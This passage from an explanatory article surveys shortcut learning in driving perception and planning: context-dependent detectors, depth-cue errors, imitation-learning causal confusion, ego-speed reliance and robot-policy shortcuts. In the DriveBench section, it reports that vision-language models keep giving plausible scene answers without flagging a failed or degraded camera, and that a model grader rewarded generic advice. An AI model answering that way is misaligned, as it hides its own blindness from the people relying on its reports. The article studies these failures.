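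They also tested image classifiers, which predict only whether an object is present, by removing objects from photographs. The classifier for computer mice had an average precision of 0.88 out of 1 on ordinary test images. But in more than 90% of cases, it gave a higher score to the photograph with the mouse erased than to at least one version that kept the mouse but had another object erased.

### Objects that get no box

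Current detectors show similar weaknesses. Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, tested five detectors, including recent ones, on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. In their main experiment, they cut out a single object and placed it unchanged on a new background that contained no other detectable objects. To measure how well object $o$ fits scene type $p$, they used *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

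$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,p)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(o,p)}{P(o)\,P(p)}}{-\log P(o,p)}.$$

The value is 0 if the object and the scene occur together as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and negative if less often. A pizza scores $+0.87$ with a pizzeria and $-0.18$ with a Zen garden.

On the new backgrounds, each detector missed 90% to 227% more objects than it had on the original images. These figures are relative increases, not miss rates. False alarms fell by 33% to 61%. The detectors mostly reported fewer objects rather than the wrong ones.

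*Average precision* (AP), a standard score, partly hides this because it combines misses and false alarms across confidence thresholds into one number. Faster R-CNN, the detector with the largest increase in misses, kept 89% of its original AP even though its misses more than tripled. Fewer false alarms can offset more misses in AP, but in emergency braking they don't make up for missing a person.

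A detector can miss an object in two ways. It may produce no usable candidate box for the object, or it may produce one but score it below the reporting threshold, as happened with the half-hidden pedestrian, whose box received a probability of 0.12. In the second case, developers can recover the object by lowering the threshold. Zlotnikov and colleagues separated the two cases by checking whether any candidate, whatever its score, had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

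On the least compatible fifth of the backgrounds, the share of objects with such a candidate fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. Lowering the threshold recovered some of the missing objects but not most of the lost candidates, which suggests that context affected detection before the final score. The difference between the two declines may be somewhat exaggerated, because the score comparison includes only objects that had a candidate on both backgrounds and so leaves out the most affected ones. Even so, a monitor that looks for uncertain detections cannot flag an object that was not detected at all.

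The detectors did best when object and scene occurred together about as often as chance would predict. They did worse on very unfamiliar pairings and, to a lesser extent, on very familiar ones, where the share of objects with a candidate fell by 9.9%. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors accept a narrower range of scale, lighting and placement against a familiar background, and that pasted objects fall outside it. This is a conjecture, but the pattern also appeared in unedited photographs. Among 36,335 objects, misses were 29% to 66% higher in the least compatible fifth than in the middle fifth, and 8% to 23% higher in the most compatible fifth. Pasting cannot explain those differences, although objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden.

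Retraining one of the detectors with about 11,000 edited images, roughly 9% more data, reduced its misses on ordinary images by 9% to 21%, depending on the kind of edit. The retrained detector also reported 22% to 36% more objects, so a braking system would need a separate check for false alarms. COCO is not driving data, so these percentages can't be applied to pedestrians on a road. Tests on driving data would still need to record objects for which the detector proposes no candidate separately from those whose candidates get low scores.

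### The right outline with the wrong label

A fall in a segmentation network's IoU for sidewalks can likewise have two causes. The network may have drawn the sidewalk's edge in the wrong place, or it may have drawn the edge correctly and labelled the area as road. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) measured the two errors separately. It adapted the Waterbirds benchmark so that a network had to outline each bird as well as label it a water bird or a land bird. The type of bird was unrelated to the background in one training set and matched it in 95% of images in the other. Each training set had about 2,460 images, and the test set contained every combination of bird type and background equally often.

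For each pixel that truly belongs to a bird, the network can give the correct type, give the other type (a *flip*), or call it background (a miss). The flip rate is

$$\text{Flip}=\frac{\text{bird pixels labelled as the other type of bird}}{\text{all bird pixels}}.$$

With a common convolutional design and ordinary cross-entropy, the stronger correlation raised flips from 5.7% to 12.6% of bird pixels, but misses only from 2.6% to 4.0%. The network still found the bird, but the background influenced which kind of bird it predicted. A transformer-based design showed the same pattern, with flips rising from 6.1% to 10.0%. Cats and dogs photographed indoors and outdoors gave similar results. Since the training set size and the test images stayed the same, the correlation in the training data is the likely cause.

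On the road, a flip could cause an empty lane to be labelled "sidewalk" even though its kerb is located correctly. A planner that treats the world model as true might then avoid the lane or, if the labels flipped the other way, treat a sidewalk as drivable. However, Achara and colleagues did not test driving scenes and used only two object classes at a time.

They did propose a warning signal that works without labels. For every pixel that the network assigns to either class, they rescale the two class probabilities to $p_1+p_2=1$ and compute the entropy

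$$r=-p_1\log p_1-p_2\log p_2,$$

which is largest when the two classes are equally likely. They average $r$ over the predicted object. Flips were most common in the tenth of images with the highest average. After training with the 95% correlation, however, flips also appeared in images with lower values of $r$. The signal therefore becomes less complete as the shortcut becomes stronger, because a network that relies heavily on the background can be wrong and confident.

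### Distance from position in the image

A small car nearby and a large one far away can look the same in a single photograph, so a network that estimates depth from one camera has to use indirect cues. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) investigated which cues the MonoDepth network had learned from KITTI, a collection of recordings made with cameras fixed rigidly to a car.

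Two cues were plausible. Let $f$ be the camera's focal length in pixels. If an object of true height $H$ appears $h$ pixels tall, its distance is

$$Z=\frac{fH}{h}.$$

If the object stands on a flat road, and the point where it touches the road lies $y$ pixels below the horizon, its distance is also

$$Z=\frac{fY}{y},$$

where $Y$ is the height of the camera above the road. The first formula uses the size of the object, which is a core cue. The second does not require the object to be recognised at all, but it holds only if the road is flat and the height and angle of the camera are known. In the KITTI recordings those conditions hardly vary, so vertical position predicts distance well.

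To separate the cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut cars out of some images and pasted them into others at simulated distances from 1 to 3 times the original. In a control set, they changed both the size and the vertical position of the car, as a real change in distance would, and MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct values. When they changed only the position, the estimates still followed the simulated distance but were slightly too high and more scattered. When they changed only the size, keeping the wheels at the same height in the picture, the estimated distance did not change, even for a car shrunk to a third of its apparent size.

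Relying on the contact point should work for objects that never appeared in training, but it worked only for some. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a refrigerator and a dog into images, the depth map showed flat road where they stood. An arbitrary triangle did register as an obstacle. The researchers then erased parts of a car and found that the bottom and side edges mattered most. Cars in KITTI nearly always have a dark shadow underneath, which supplies a strong bottom edge. After the researchers painted a similar shadow under the refrigerator and the dog, both registered, although the depth map showed the refrigerator only up to the line between its two doors.

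The shadow is a second false cue. It shows where most cars in the recordings meet the road, but an obstacle may lack one in flat light or if its colour matches the asphalt. If a refrigerator has fallen off a lorry and the depth map shows open road in its place, the map gives a system that relies on it no signal to brake.

### What a small change in pitch does

The second formula also depends on where the camera points. When a car brakes, its nose dips and the whole scene moves up in the image. A network could correct for this by finding the horizon, or it could treat the camera's angle as fixed. Van Dijk and de Croon found that MonoDepth corrected only partly. In ordinary KITTI images, they compared the true horizon with the one implied by the estimated road surface and found a slope of 0.60, where 1 would mean full correction and 0 would mean none. They then imitated larger changes of about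 2 to 3 degrees by cropping the images at different heights, which gave a slope of 0.71. The network also corrected only partly for sideways tilt.

The effect on distance follows from the geometry. If the camera tips down by an angle $\theta$, the contact point moves up by about $f\tan\theta$ pixels. Suppose that the network corrects for a share $c$ of this shift. Its estimate is then

$$\hat Z=\frac{fY}{y-(1-c)f\tan\theta}=\frac{Z}{1-(1-c)\dfrac{Z\tan\theta}{Y}}.$$

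The focal length cancels out, and the relative error grows with distance. For a camera 1.5 m above the road and a downward tilt of one degree, the estimates are:

| True distance | No correction ($c=0$) | $c=0.60$ | $c=0.71$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 18.2 m | 16.1 m | 15.8 m |
| 30 m | 46.1 m | 34.9 m | 33.4 m |
| 60 m | 199 m | 83.3 m | 75.2 m |

Even with the better correction, an obstacle 30 m away appears 3.4 m too far off. At 50 km/h, the car covers 3.4 m in about a quarter of a second. The direction of the error also matters, because braking tips the camera down and makes the obstacle seem farther away just when the car needs to stop for it. An upward tilt, such as from a heavy load in the boot, makes obstacles seem too close.

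The calculation assumes that the slopes measured for the road surface also apply to obstacles. Van Dijk and de Croon confirmed that pitch changed the estimated distance to obstacles, but they did not express that effect as a single coefficient. With $c=0.71$, the formula gives an error of 11% at 15 m and 25% at 30 m. These figures are nevertheless in line with *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation Framework for Vehicle Safety Systems* (2026), which puts the error from a two-degree pitch at more than 10% at typical following distances.

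### Cameras at a different height

Van Dijk and de Croon tested only MonoDepth, an old network. In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a related dependence in newer *monocular 3D detectors*, which use one image to place a three-dimensional box around each vehicle. A detector trained on recordings from a passenger car may therefore not work on a lorry or a small delivery robot, where the camera sits at a different height. Real datasets almost never contain the same kind of scene recorded from several camera heights, so the researchers used CARLA, a driving simulator.

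They trained a detector called GUP Net at car height and then moved the camera. A detection counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true one by at least 70% in three dimensions:

| Camera height relative to a car | 0.70 m lower | Same | 0.76 m higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, trained at car height | 9.5% | 53.8% | 7.2% |
| AP, trained at the tested height | 71.0% | 53.8% | 62.3% |
| Mean depth error, trained at car height | +0.53 m | +0.03 m | −0.63 m |

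The second row shows that images from the new viewpoints contain the information needed to place the boxes, but the detector trained at car height had learned a rule that was valid at only one height. AP fell so far partly because the criterion is strict. An error of half a metre is enough to bring the overlap with a car below the required 70%. With a required overlap of 50%, AP still fell from 76.5% to about 41% in both directions. A second detector gave similar results.

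When Kumar and colleagues replaced the predicted depth with the true depth and left everything else alone, AP rose from 9.5% to 34.8% at the lower height and from 7.2% to 39.0% at the higher one. No other single correction helped as much. To explain the sign of the error, they model the detector as a straight line that turns the vertical position $v$ of an object's centre into a depth:

$$\hat z=z_{\max}-\beta\,(v-v_0),$$

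where $v_0$ is the optical centre of the image and $\beta$ is positive, so that lower in the image means nearer. Raising the camera by $\Delta H$ moves an object at depth $z$ down by $f\Delta H/z$ pixels. The average error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat z-z)=-\frac{\beta f\,\Delta H}{z}.$$

A higher camera makes objects seem too close, and a lower one makes them seem too far away, as in the table. A delivery robot's camera is lower than a passenger car's, so a robot using a detector from a car would tend to overestimate the distance to the vehicles around it.

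To correct this, they average the learned depth with a depth computed from the camera's known height and the point where the object meets the ground, $z=fH/(v_b-v_0)$, where $H$ is now the camera height and $v_b$ the position of that point. They report that the two estimates err in opposite directions, so averaging cancels much of the error. Their measurements support this, since a detector that used only the ground-based depth erred by −0.80 m at the lower height and +0.55 m at the higher.

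The proof for the ground-based part is less convincing than the measurements. It neglects the shift of the contact point, although that shift exactly offsets the change in camera height. On a flat road, the formula gives the true depth at any camera height if the contact point is located correctly. The measured error must therefore have another source. One possibility is that the network misplaces the contact point when the viewpoint is unfamiliar.

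Averaging raised AP to 19.5% at the lower height and 27.3% at the higher, still far below the 71.0% and 62.3% that training at the right height achieved. It also brought the mean depth error close to zero, but positive and negative errors cancel in that mean, so individual boxes can still be badly placed. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) states that the method does not fully solve the problem.

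Other recent work gives the network information about the camera. According to *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), some newer models take the camera's internal parameters, such as its focal length, as an input, while others first convert every image to a standard camera. This handles a change of lens, but not a change in height or pitch, which depend on how the camera is mounted. *DAPM* (2026), a paper on drones, also accounts for the mounting. It uses the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view to compute how far away flat ground would be at each pixel, and gives the network this map as an additional input. The map is a hint rather than a fixed constraint, because real ground is uneven and measurements of the camera's pose contain errors. A car using the same approach would need up-to-date pose measurements, since a heavy load or a replacement windscreen could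 change the camera's pose.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

Tests of pedestrian detectors by age, sex, skin tone and lighting measure differences in outcome but not their causes. One possible cause is that a group is under-represented in training. If so, adding images of that group should narrow the gap. Another is that the network relies on a correlation. If so, the gap should change when similar people appear in different surroundings. Some people may also be harder to see because they fill fewer pixels or stand out less from the background.

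Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight published detectors on 8,311 street images from four test collections. Annotators labelled each pedestrian as child or adult and as male or female. Skin-tone labels already existed for one of the collections, recorded in the United States. The researchers included only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them. The average miss rates were:

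| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

**Age.** The gap between children and adults is by far the largest, at 20 percentage points over all images, and all eight detectors showed it. Li and colleagues attribute it to size, since both children and undetected pedestrians tend to have small boxes. This is geometrically plausible, because by $Z=fH/h$ a 1.2 m child at 20 m is as tall in the image as a 1.8 m adult at 30 m. But they did not compare children and adults of equal height in the image, so they did not establish how much of the gap is due to size.

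Under-representation is also a plausible cause. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, and if the training data had similar proportions, the detectors were trained on few children. Li and colleagues tested for an effect of imbalance by randomly discarding four fifths of the adults from the test data, and the gap hardly changed. This confirms that the measured gap is stable, but it cannot show how a detector trained on more children would perform. They did not test for a correlation with the surroundings, and none of their results points to one.

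**Skin tone.** Overall miss rates were almost equal, at 30.2% for lighter-skinned and 29.7% for darker-skinned people. All four general-purpose detectors missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them. Darker-skinned people made up 22% of those with skin-tone labels, so being a minority in the data does not automatically lead to more misses. By contrast, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. The conflicting results come from different detectors and measures, so they don't establish whether there is a general bias.

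**Lighting.** Miss rates rose at night for every group, but the increase varied widely between detectors. For men, Faster R-CNN's miss rate rose from 3.7% to 4.4%, while that of ALFNet, a specialised pedestrian detector, rose from 24.5% to 57.3%. Faster R-CNN found nearly all the men in the same night images, so darkness alone does not explain ALFNet's losses. A shortage of night scenes in ALFNet's training data could explain the difference, and so could its design. Retraining ALFNet with more night images would help to separate these two explanations.

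The gap between men and women appeared only at night, when six of the eight detectors missed women significantly more often. A learned correlation could explain this, because darkness makes every pedestrian harder to see, and in the half-hidden pedestrian example, context changed the outcome only where the body was hard to see. Differences in height or clothing could also explain it. Track tests with reflective strips have found that clothing affects how production cars respond to pedestrians. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

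Khoshkdahan and colleagues extended such tests to 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities and eight detectors, some of which Li and colleagues had also used. They derived each person's pose from labelled joints. The detectors more often missed people who had parallel legs, had straight elbows or were seen from the side. The side view is the most worrying, because people crossing the road typically appear side-on to an approaching car.

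The detectors missed pedestrians with straight elbows more often than those with bent elbows, even though 74.7% of the pedestrians had straight elbows. This is evidence against rarity as a general explanation. Parallel legs were less common, at 38.9%, but not rare. A simpler explanation is that spread legs and bent arms give a body a more distinctive outline. If so, the detectors are relying on core cues that some poses lack.

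Their results for hidden joints fit this account. Hiding the lower body impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, ALFNet's miss rate was about 31 percentage points higher for people with a hidden ankle than for people with a visible one. For Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate detector in the test, the difference was about 9 points. Parked cars hide the lower body of a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, and with such a weak view, whether the detector reports a person can depend on whether there is a crossing.

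## False cues learned from recorded driving and from language

When someone steps out from behind a parked car, an attentive driver brakes. From then on, every recorded frame contains both the person and traces of the driver's reaction. The car is slower, its nose has dipped, and a dashboard lamp may be lit. These traces often predict the driver's next action better than the view of the road does. A network trained on the recordings can therefore learn to respond to the traces, which are absent when the network itself has to start braking.

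The problem is most direct in *end-to-end* driving systems, where one network turns sensor signals into a planned path or into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Developers often train them by *imitation learning*. Its simplest form, *behaviour cloning*, is supervised training with the driver's recorded action as the label. The recordings contain what the driver did but not why, so the network learns to rely on whatever predicts the action.

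### Copying the driver's last action

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem by imagining two networks. The first network's input shows the windscreen and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up when the driver brakes. The second network's input is the same image with the dashboard masked. Both imitate the recordings well, but the first learns to brake when the lamp is on. On the road, the lamp stays dark until the car brakes, so this network never starts braking. In such *causal confusion*, a network treats something that merely accompanies the driver's action as its cause. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the underlying structure as a hidden common cause, since the hazard on the road makes the driver brake, which also lights the lamp.

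This shortcut can be very accurate on recorded driving. Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames per second and the driver brakes once, for two seconds. The rule "repeat the action from the previous frame" is wrong in only 2 of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends, so it is 99.7% accurate. But one of those errors occurs when the car has to respond to the hazard, and a car that sets off with its brakes released and follows this rule will never brake.

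Held-out recordings don't expose the rule, because a human produced the previous action in those too. De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on simple control tasks and video games. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. When the networks had to act themselves, those with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, the network with the extra information scored lower when it played, even though it had a lower error on held-out data.

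De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a near-photorealistic driving game. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them (perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove much worse, with a distance score of 145 against 269 and an average of 6.5 collisions against 3.4. Although the collision counts varied widely between runs, the network given past positions did worse on every driving measure.

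Not everyone accepts the causal explanation. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work attributed such failures to *covariate shift*, in which a network's small errors take it into situations the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones. De Haan and colleagues argue that the damage from this shift is often due to causal confusion. Experiments can distinguish the two explanations. If someone switched the brake lamp on by hand, a causally confused network would brake, although the human driver would not. Several later studies use this method of changing one input and leaving the rest alone.

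### The inertia problem

The same kind of rule can keep a car stopped. A car that waits 30 seconds at a red light produces 300 frames of being stopped and one of starting to move, so "if stopped, stay stopped" is almost always right. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the *inertia problem* in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

They trained networks on up to 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in one town of the CARLA simulator. Each network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The researchers then let the networks drive. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. They found that episodes in which the car simply stood still became more common as the amount of training data grew. Their results for empty streets, with timeouts from any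 cause, show where this mattered:

| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours of data | Timeouts, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours of data | Timeouts, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| New town, familiar weather | 66% | 13% | 72% | 8% |
| New town, new weather | 91% | 4% | 55% | 42% |

Timeouts did not increase in every condition, and they fell slightly in the new town under familiar weather. But ten times as much data clearly did not remove the problem, and the result in the last row was far worse with the larger dataset. The network that timed out in 42% of episodes under new conditions did so in only 2% under its training conditions, as the first row shows, so a driving test reveals a shortcut only if it includes conditions in which the shortcut fails.

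Chance also affects which hazards a network develops. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks that differed only in the random seed. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing threatened it. This is an example of underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Without the speed input, a network cannot determine the car's speed from a single image, so it cannot learn when to accelerate or brake. Codevilla and colleagues instead made the network predict its speed from the image as a second task, which encouraged it to use visual evidence such as free space and traffic lights. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving. On a real road, a car that stays still after the light turns green risks a rear-end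 collision.

### Planning scores without a camera

In a *closed-loop* test of a driving network, the network's output moves the car, in a simulator or on a road, so each decision affects what the network sees next. In an *open-loop* test, the network plans a path from recorded frames, and software compares the plan with what the human driver did. Open-loop tests are popular because they use real recordings and avoid the unrealistic images and traffic of simulators. But the network's plan never moves the car, so the car's state in every frame is the result of a human's decisions.

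Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested what such scores measure on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives. They built a small network called Ego-MLP that has no camera. It receives only the car's velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command. They compared it with two well-known planners, UniAD and VAD, each with and without information about the car's own motion. All figures are averages over the first three seconds of the plan:

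| Planner | Distance from the driver's path | Plans that hit another road user | Plans that cross a road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras without own motion | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras without own motion | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
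| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Ego-MLP, a network without a camera, matched the full planners on the two usual measures, distance and collisions. One reason is that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight-ahead driving, where continuing the current motion is usually correct. On the road-edge measure that Li and colleagues added, Ego-MLP did worse than both versions of UniAD and the version of VAD that also receives the car's own motion, but better than VAD with cameras alone.

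Li and colleagues then changed VAD's inputs one at a time. With blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its average distance from the driver's path rose only from 0.37 m to 0.46 m. The collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54% and the road-edge rate from 2.47% to 3.71%, so the paper's description of the planning as largely unaffected is fair for distance but too generous for safety. VAD did use its cameras, but in a small share of cases that barely changed the average distance.

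Changing the speed input had a much larger effect. The error grew to 3.2 m when the researchers halved the reported speed or raised it by half, and to 6.2 m when they set it to zero. The error is roughly proportional to the change in speed, as if VAD mainly extended the current speed into the future. Some sensitivity to speed is correct, since a faster car travels farther in three seconds, but a strong response to speed is dangerous when the response to the road is weak. In a recording, a car approaching a pedestrian is already slowing, so extending its motion gives a safe plan. When the network drives, no human driver has slowed the car, so extending its motion takes it towards the pedestrian at full speed.

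Open-loop averages can even get worse when perception improves. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera-only planner to also recognise the map around it. Its collision rate fell from 2.25% to 0.78% in turns but rose from 0.40% to 0.91% on straight roads. Turns made up only 13% of the evaluation data, so the overall score got worse. They ran no closed-loop tests, so their results do not show how often these planners would crash. Closed-loop results from Codevilla and colleagues make it likely that reliance on speed would affect actual driving, although they tested an older and simpler network.

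### Own speed in the prediction of pedestrians

Many driving systems keep perception and planning separate and include a network that predicts whether a pedestrian will cross in front of the car. Developers usually train this network on recordings from a human-driven car, and its inputs often include that car's speed.

A network given a car's speed can largely infer whether the driver is letting a pedestrian cross, without using any information about the pedestrian. In *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025), drivers who gave way to pedestrians at intersections without signals averaged 16 km/h, and those who did not averaged 44 km/h. Three quarters of the first group were driving below about 20 km/h, and three quarters of the second were driving above about 37 km/h.

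*IntFormer* (2021) found that the car's speed was the most important input on PIE, a collection of street recordings from Toronto. Lorenzo, Parra Alonso and colleagues (2021) also flagged speed as a problematic source of data in *CAPformer*. Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*. They trained a model on speed alone, and it scored 0.74 on F1, a measure out of 1 that accounts for both missed crossings and false alarms. They also examined five full networks, which use the pedestrian's position, pose and image as well as speed, and three of these have lower published scores, of 0.64 to 0.71. The comparison is rough because the test set-ups may differ, but a model with no information about the pedestrian should not score close to models that have it.

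Azarmi and colleagues next looked at cases in which the car's speed was misleading. In 17 test recordings, a person crossed while the car was accelerating. The best network predicted 7 of these crossings and the two worst predicted 2 each. In another 28 cases, people crossed while the car had a green light, mostly on a road into which it was turning, and the networks predicted between 21% and 46% of the crossings. The same networks have published accuracies of 81% to 92% on ordinary test data. The two groups are small and may be difficult for other reasons, so the researchers also swapped car speeds between recordings without changing anything about the pedestrians. For people who crossed in front of a slowing car, substituting speeds from cars that had not slowed lowered F1 by 9.7%. The reverse swap, for people who did not cross, lowered it by 10.3%.

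The car's speed is arguably worth keeping as an input because it partly causes pedestrians' behaviour. People do wait for fast cars and cross in front of slow ones. But this becomes a problem if the car slows only when it predicts a crossing, because it predicts crossings mainly after it has already slowed. A car approaching at 44 km/h would then tend to predict that the person at the kerb will wait, and so would tend not to slow down.

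Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This reduced the effect of the swaps to 6.1% and 8.3% but did not improve the predictions. The effect probably remains large because the distance to someone standing ahead shrinks at exactly the car's speed. All these tests used recordings. A closed-loop test should expose the circularity if the simulated pedestrians sometimes step out in front of a car that has not slowed. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) still describes PIE as one of the two most popular datasets for this task.

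### Answers from text and typical scenes

*Vision-language models* (VLMs) take images and text and reply in text. Developers use them in driving partly because the model can explain a decision in words, which seems to offer a check on what it saw. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested that assumption with a benchmark called DriveBench. They asked 12 models about road scenes under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of degradation such as darkness, fog and lost frames, and completely black images. Some questions were multiple-choice, such as whether a marked vehicle was turning or going ahead. With three options, guessing gives about 33%:

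| Accuracy on perception questions | Clean image | No image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

Four of the VLMs did about as well without the image as with it. The other three did much worse without it, and model size does not explain the difference. People scored 93.3% on clean images and much lower on degraded ones, which confirms that the degradation removed useful information.

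The models could answer without seeing the images for two reasons. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues built the benchmark, "going straight" was the correct answer to 78.6% of the questions about the car's own movement. They rebalanced the answers, but the questions still included the name of a camera and a position in its image, from which a model can guess how a vehicle there usually moves. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" under every kind of image degradation, although it could often name the degradation when asked.

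Another language model graded the replies to open questions. GPT-4o's grade for planning was 75.8 out of 100 with images and 73.2 without, so the grader evidently gave high grades to plausible general advice. On multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, GPT-4o answered 25.5% correctly, about what guessing among four options would give, yet its replies received a grade of 45.4 with images and 50.0 without.

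A driving system that relied on such a model could keep receiving plausible descriptions, with no warning, after its camera failed. When Xie and colleagues mentioned the image degradation in the question, several models replied that they could not tell, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points for dark images. The models could recognise the problem but seldom mentioned it unprompted. DriveBench contains only questions and answers, so it does not measure what a car would do, and the models tested on it are now old.

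### How separate collections create false cues

Developers often combine recordings from different cities, vehicles and camera set-ups. Research on robot arms suggests that this can create correlations that none of the collections contains on its own. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on Open X-Embodiment, which pools more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. They told three of these models to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appeared only in a different part of the training data. In another test, they trained a robot on one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction with the camera at viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first.

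Their analysis uses two collections of equal size. Let $u$ be what matters for the task, such as the instruction, and $v$ something irrelevant, such as the viewpoint. Suppose that the two are independent within each collection and that the collections have no values of either in common. The viewpoint then reveals which collection a recording came from, which is one bit of information about the instruction. As a share of the total variety, the link is

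$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within the two collections. If each collection has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C=0$ and the link is perfect. With eight equally common values of each, $C=12$ and the share drops to 0.25.

More variety weakens the link between viewpoint and instruction, but one bit of information remains because the viewpoint still identifies the collection. Covering the same instructions and viewpoints equally in both collections removes the link. A carmaker that recorded city streets with one camera mounting and motorways with another could create the same kind of link between the look of the image and the usual speed. This is an inference from robotics, and Xing and colleagues did not test it on roads.

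Newer robot models show related weaknesses. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, put three to five irrelevant objects on the table in simulated tasks. The success rate of one model, π0.5, fell from 94% to 61% at stacking blocks and from 82% to 46% at threading. When the researchers trained the same model to attend to the relevant regions, its success rate in the cluttered scenes was 88% at stacking and 77% at threading. Much of the loss therefore came from what the model had learned to look at, rather than from clutter making the tasks harder.

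### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

Recent *vision-language-action* (VLA) models combine images, language and a planned path in one network. Some, such as Alpamayo-1.5, also produce a chain of reasoning about the scene. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) reports that driving systems that use language have done better in closed-loop tests than earlier end-to-end systems. This is real progress, because a car that only copied its own motion would do badly in these tests. But according to the paper, it is unclear whether the gains come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts through language, because standard driving scores do not distinguish between them.

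More specific tests give reason for doubt. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell which objects in a real scene cause the car's behaviour, which could matter but currently do not, and which are distractions. A green light, for example, is an active cause if the car proceeds because of it. Of 13 models, including 10 driving VLAs, the best answered 70.6% of the questions correctly and four did worse than chance. The benchmark also changes the premise of a scene and checks the planned path. Most models either overreacted or kept to their original path, and across models, the accuracy of the answers did not correlate with the quality of the actions.

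Existing fixes for the older shortcuts are narrow. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* groups the inertia problem, the copying of past actions and the robots' reliance on viewpoint into one family. Each has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that any of these fixes works for another. The general alternative is to let the network drive and ask an expert what to do in the situations it reaches, but this is expensive.

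*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons a planner ignores a pedestrian, which the blank-image tests cannot separate. The planner may have no internal representation of the person, or it may have one that doesn't affect the planned path. More pedestrian recordings could help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. A VLA model might even describe the pedestrian correctly while planning to continue at the current speed, so its description is not evidence that the car will brake.

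## How misperception leads to collisions, and what roads and test tracks show

Most perception errors cause no collision. If a detector loses a pedestrian for a tenth of a second, the car's behavior hardly changes. While the car is stopped at a red light, the detector can miss her for two seconds without consequence. Whether an error causes harm depends on how long it lasts and on what the car and the people around it are doing at the time.

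### From missed frames to a lost track

A detector typically processes frames one at a time, at a rate of, say, ten per second. Separate software, the *tracker*, links the detections of each object across frames into a *track* and uses the track to estimate where the object is heading. When the detector misses an object, the tracker keeps the track for a while, assuming the object is still there. If the misses continue, the tracker deletes the track, and the planner treats the space as empty.

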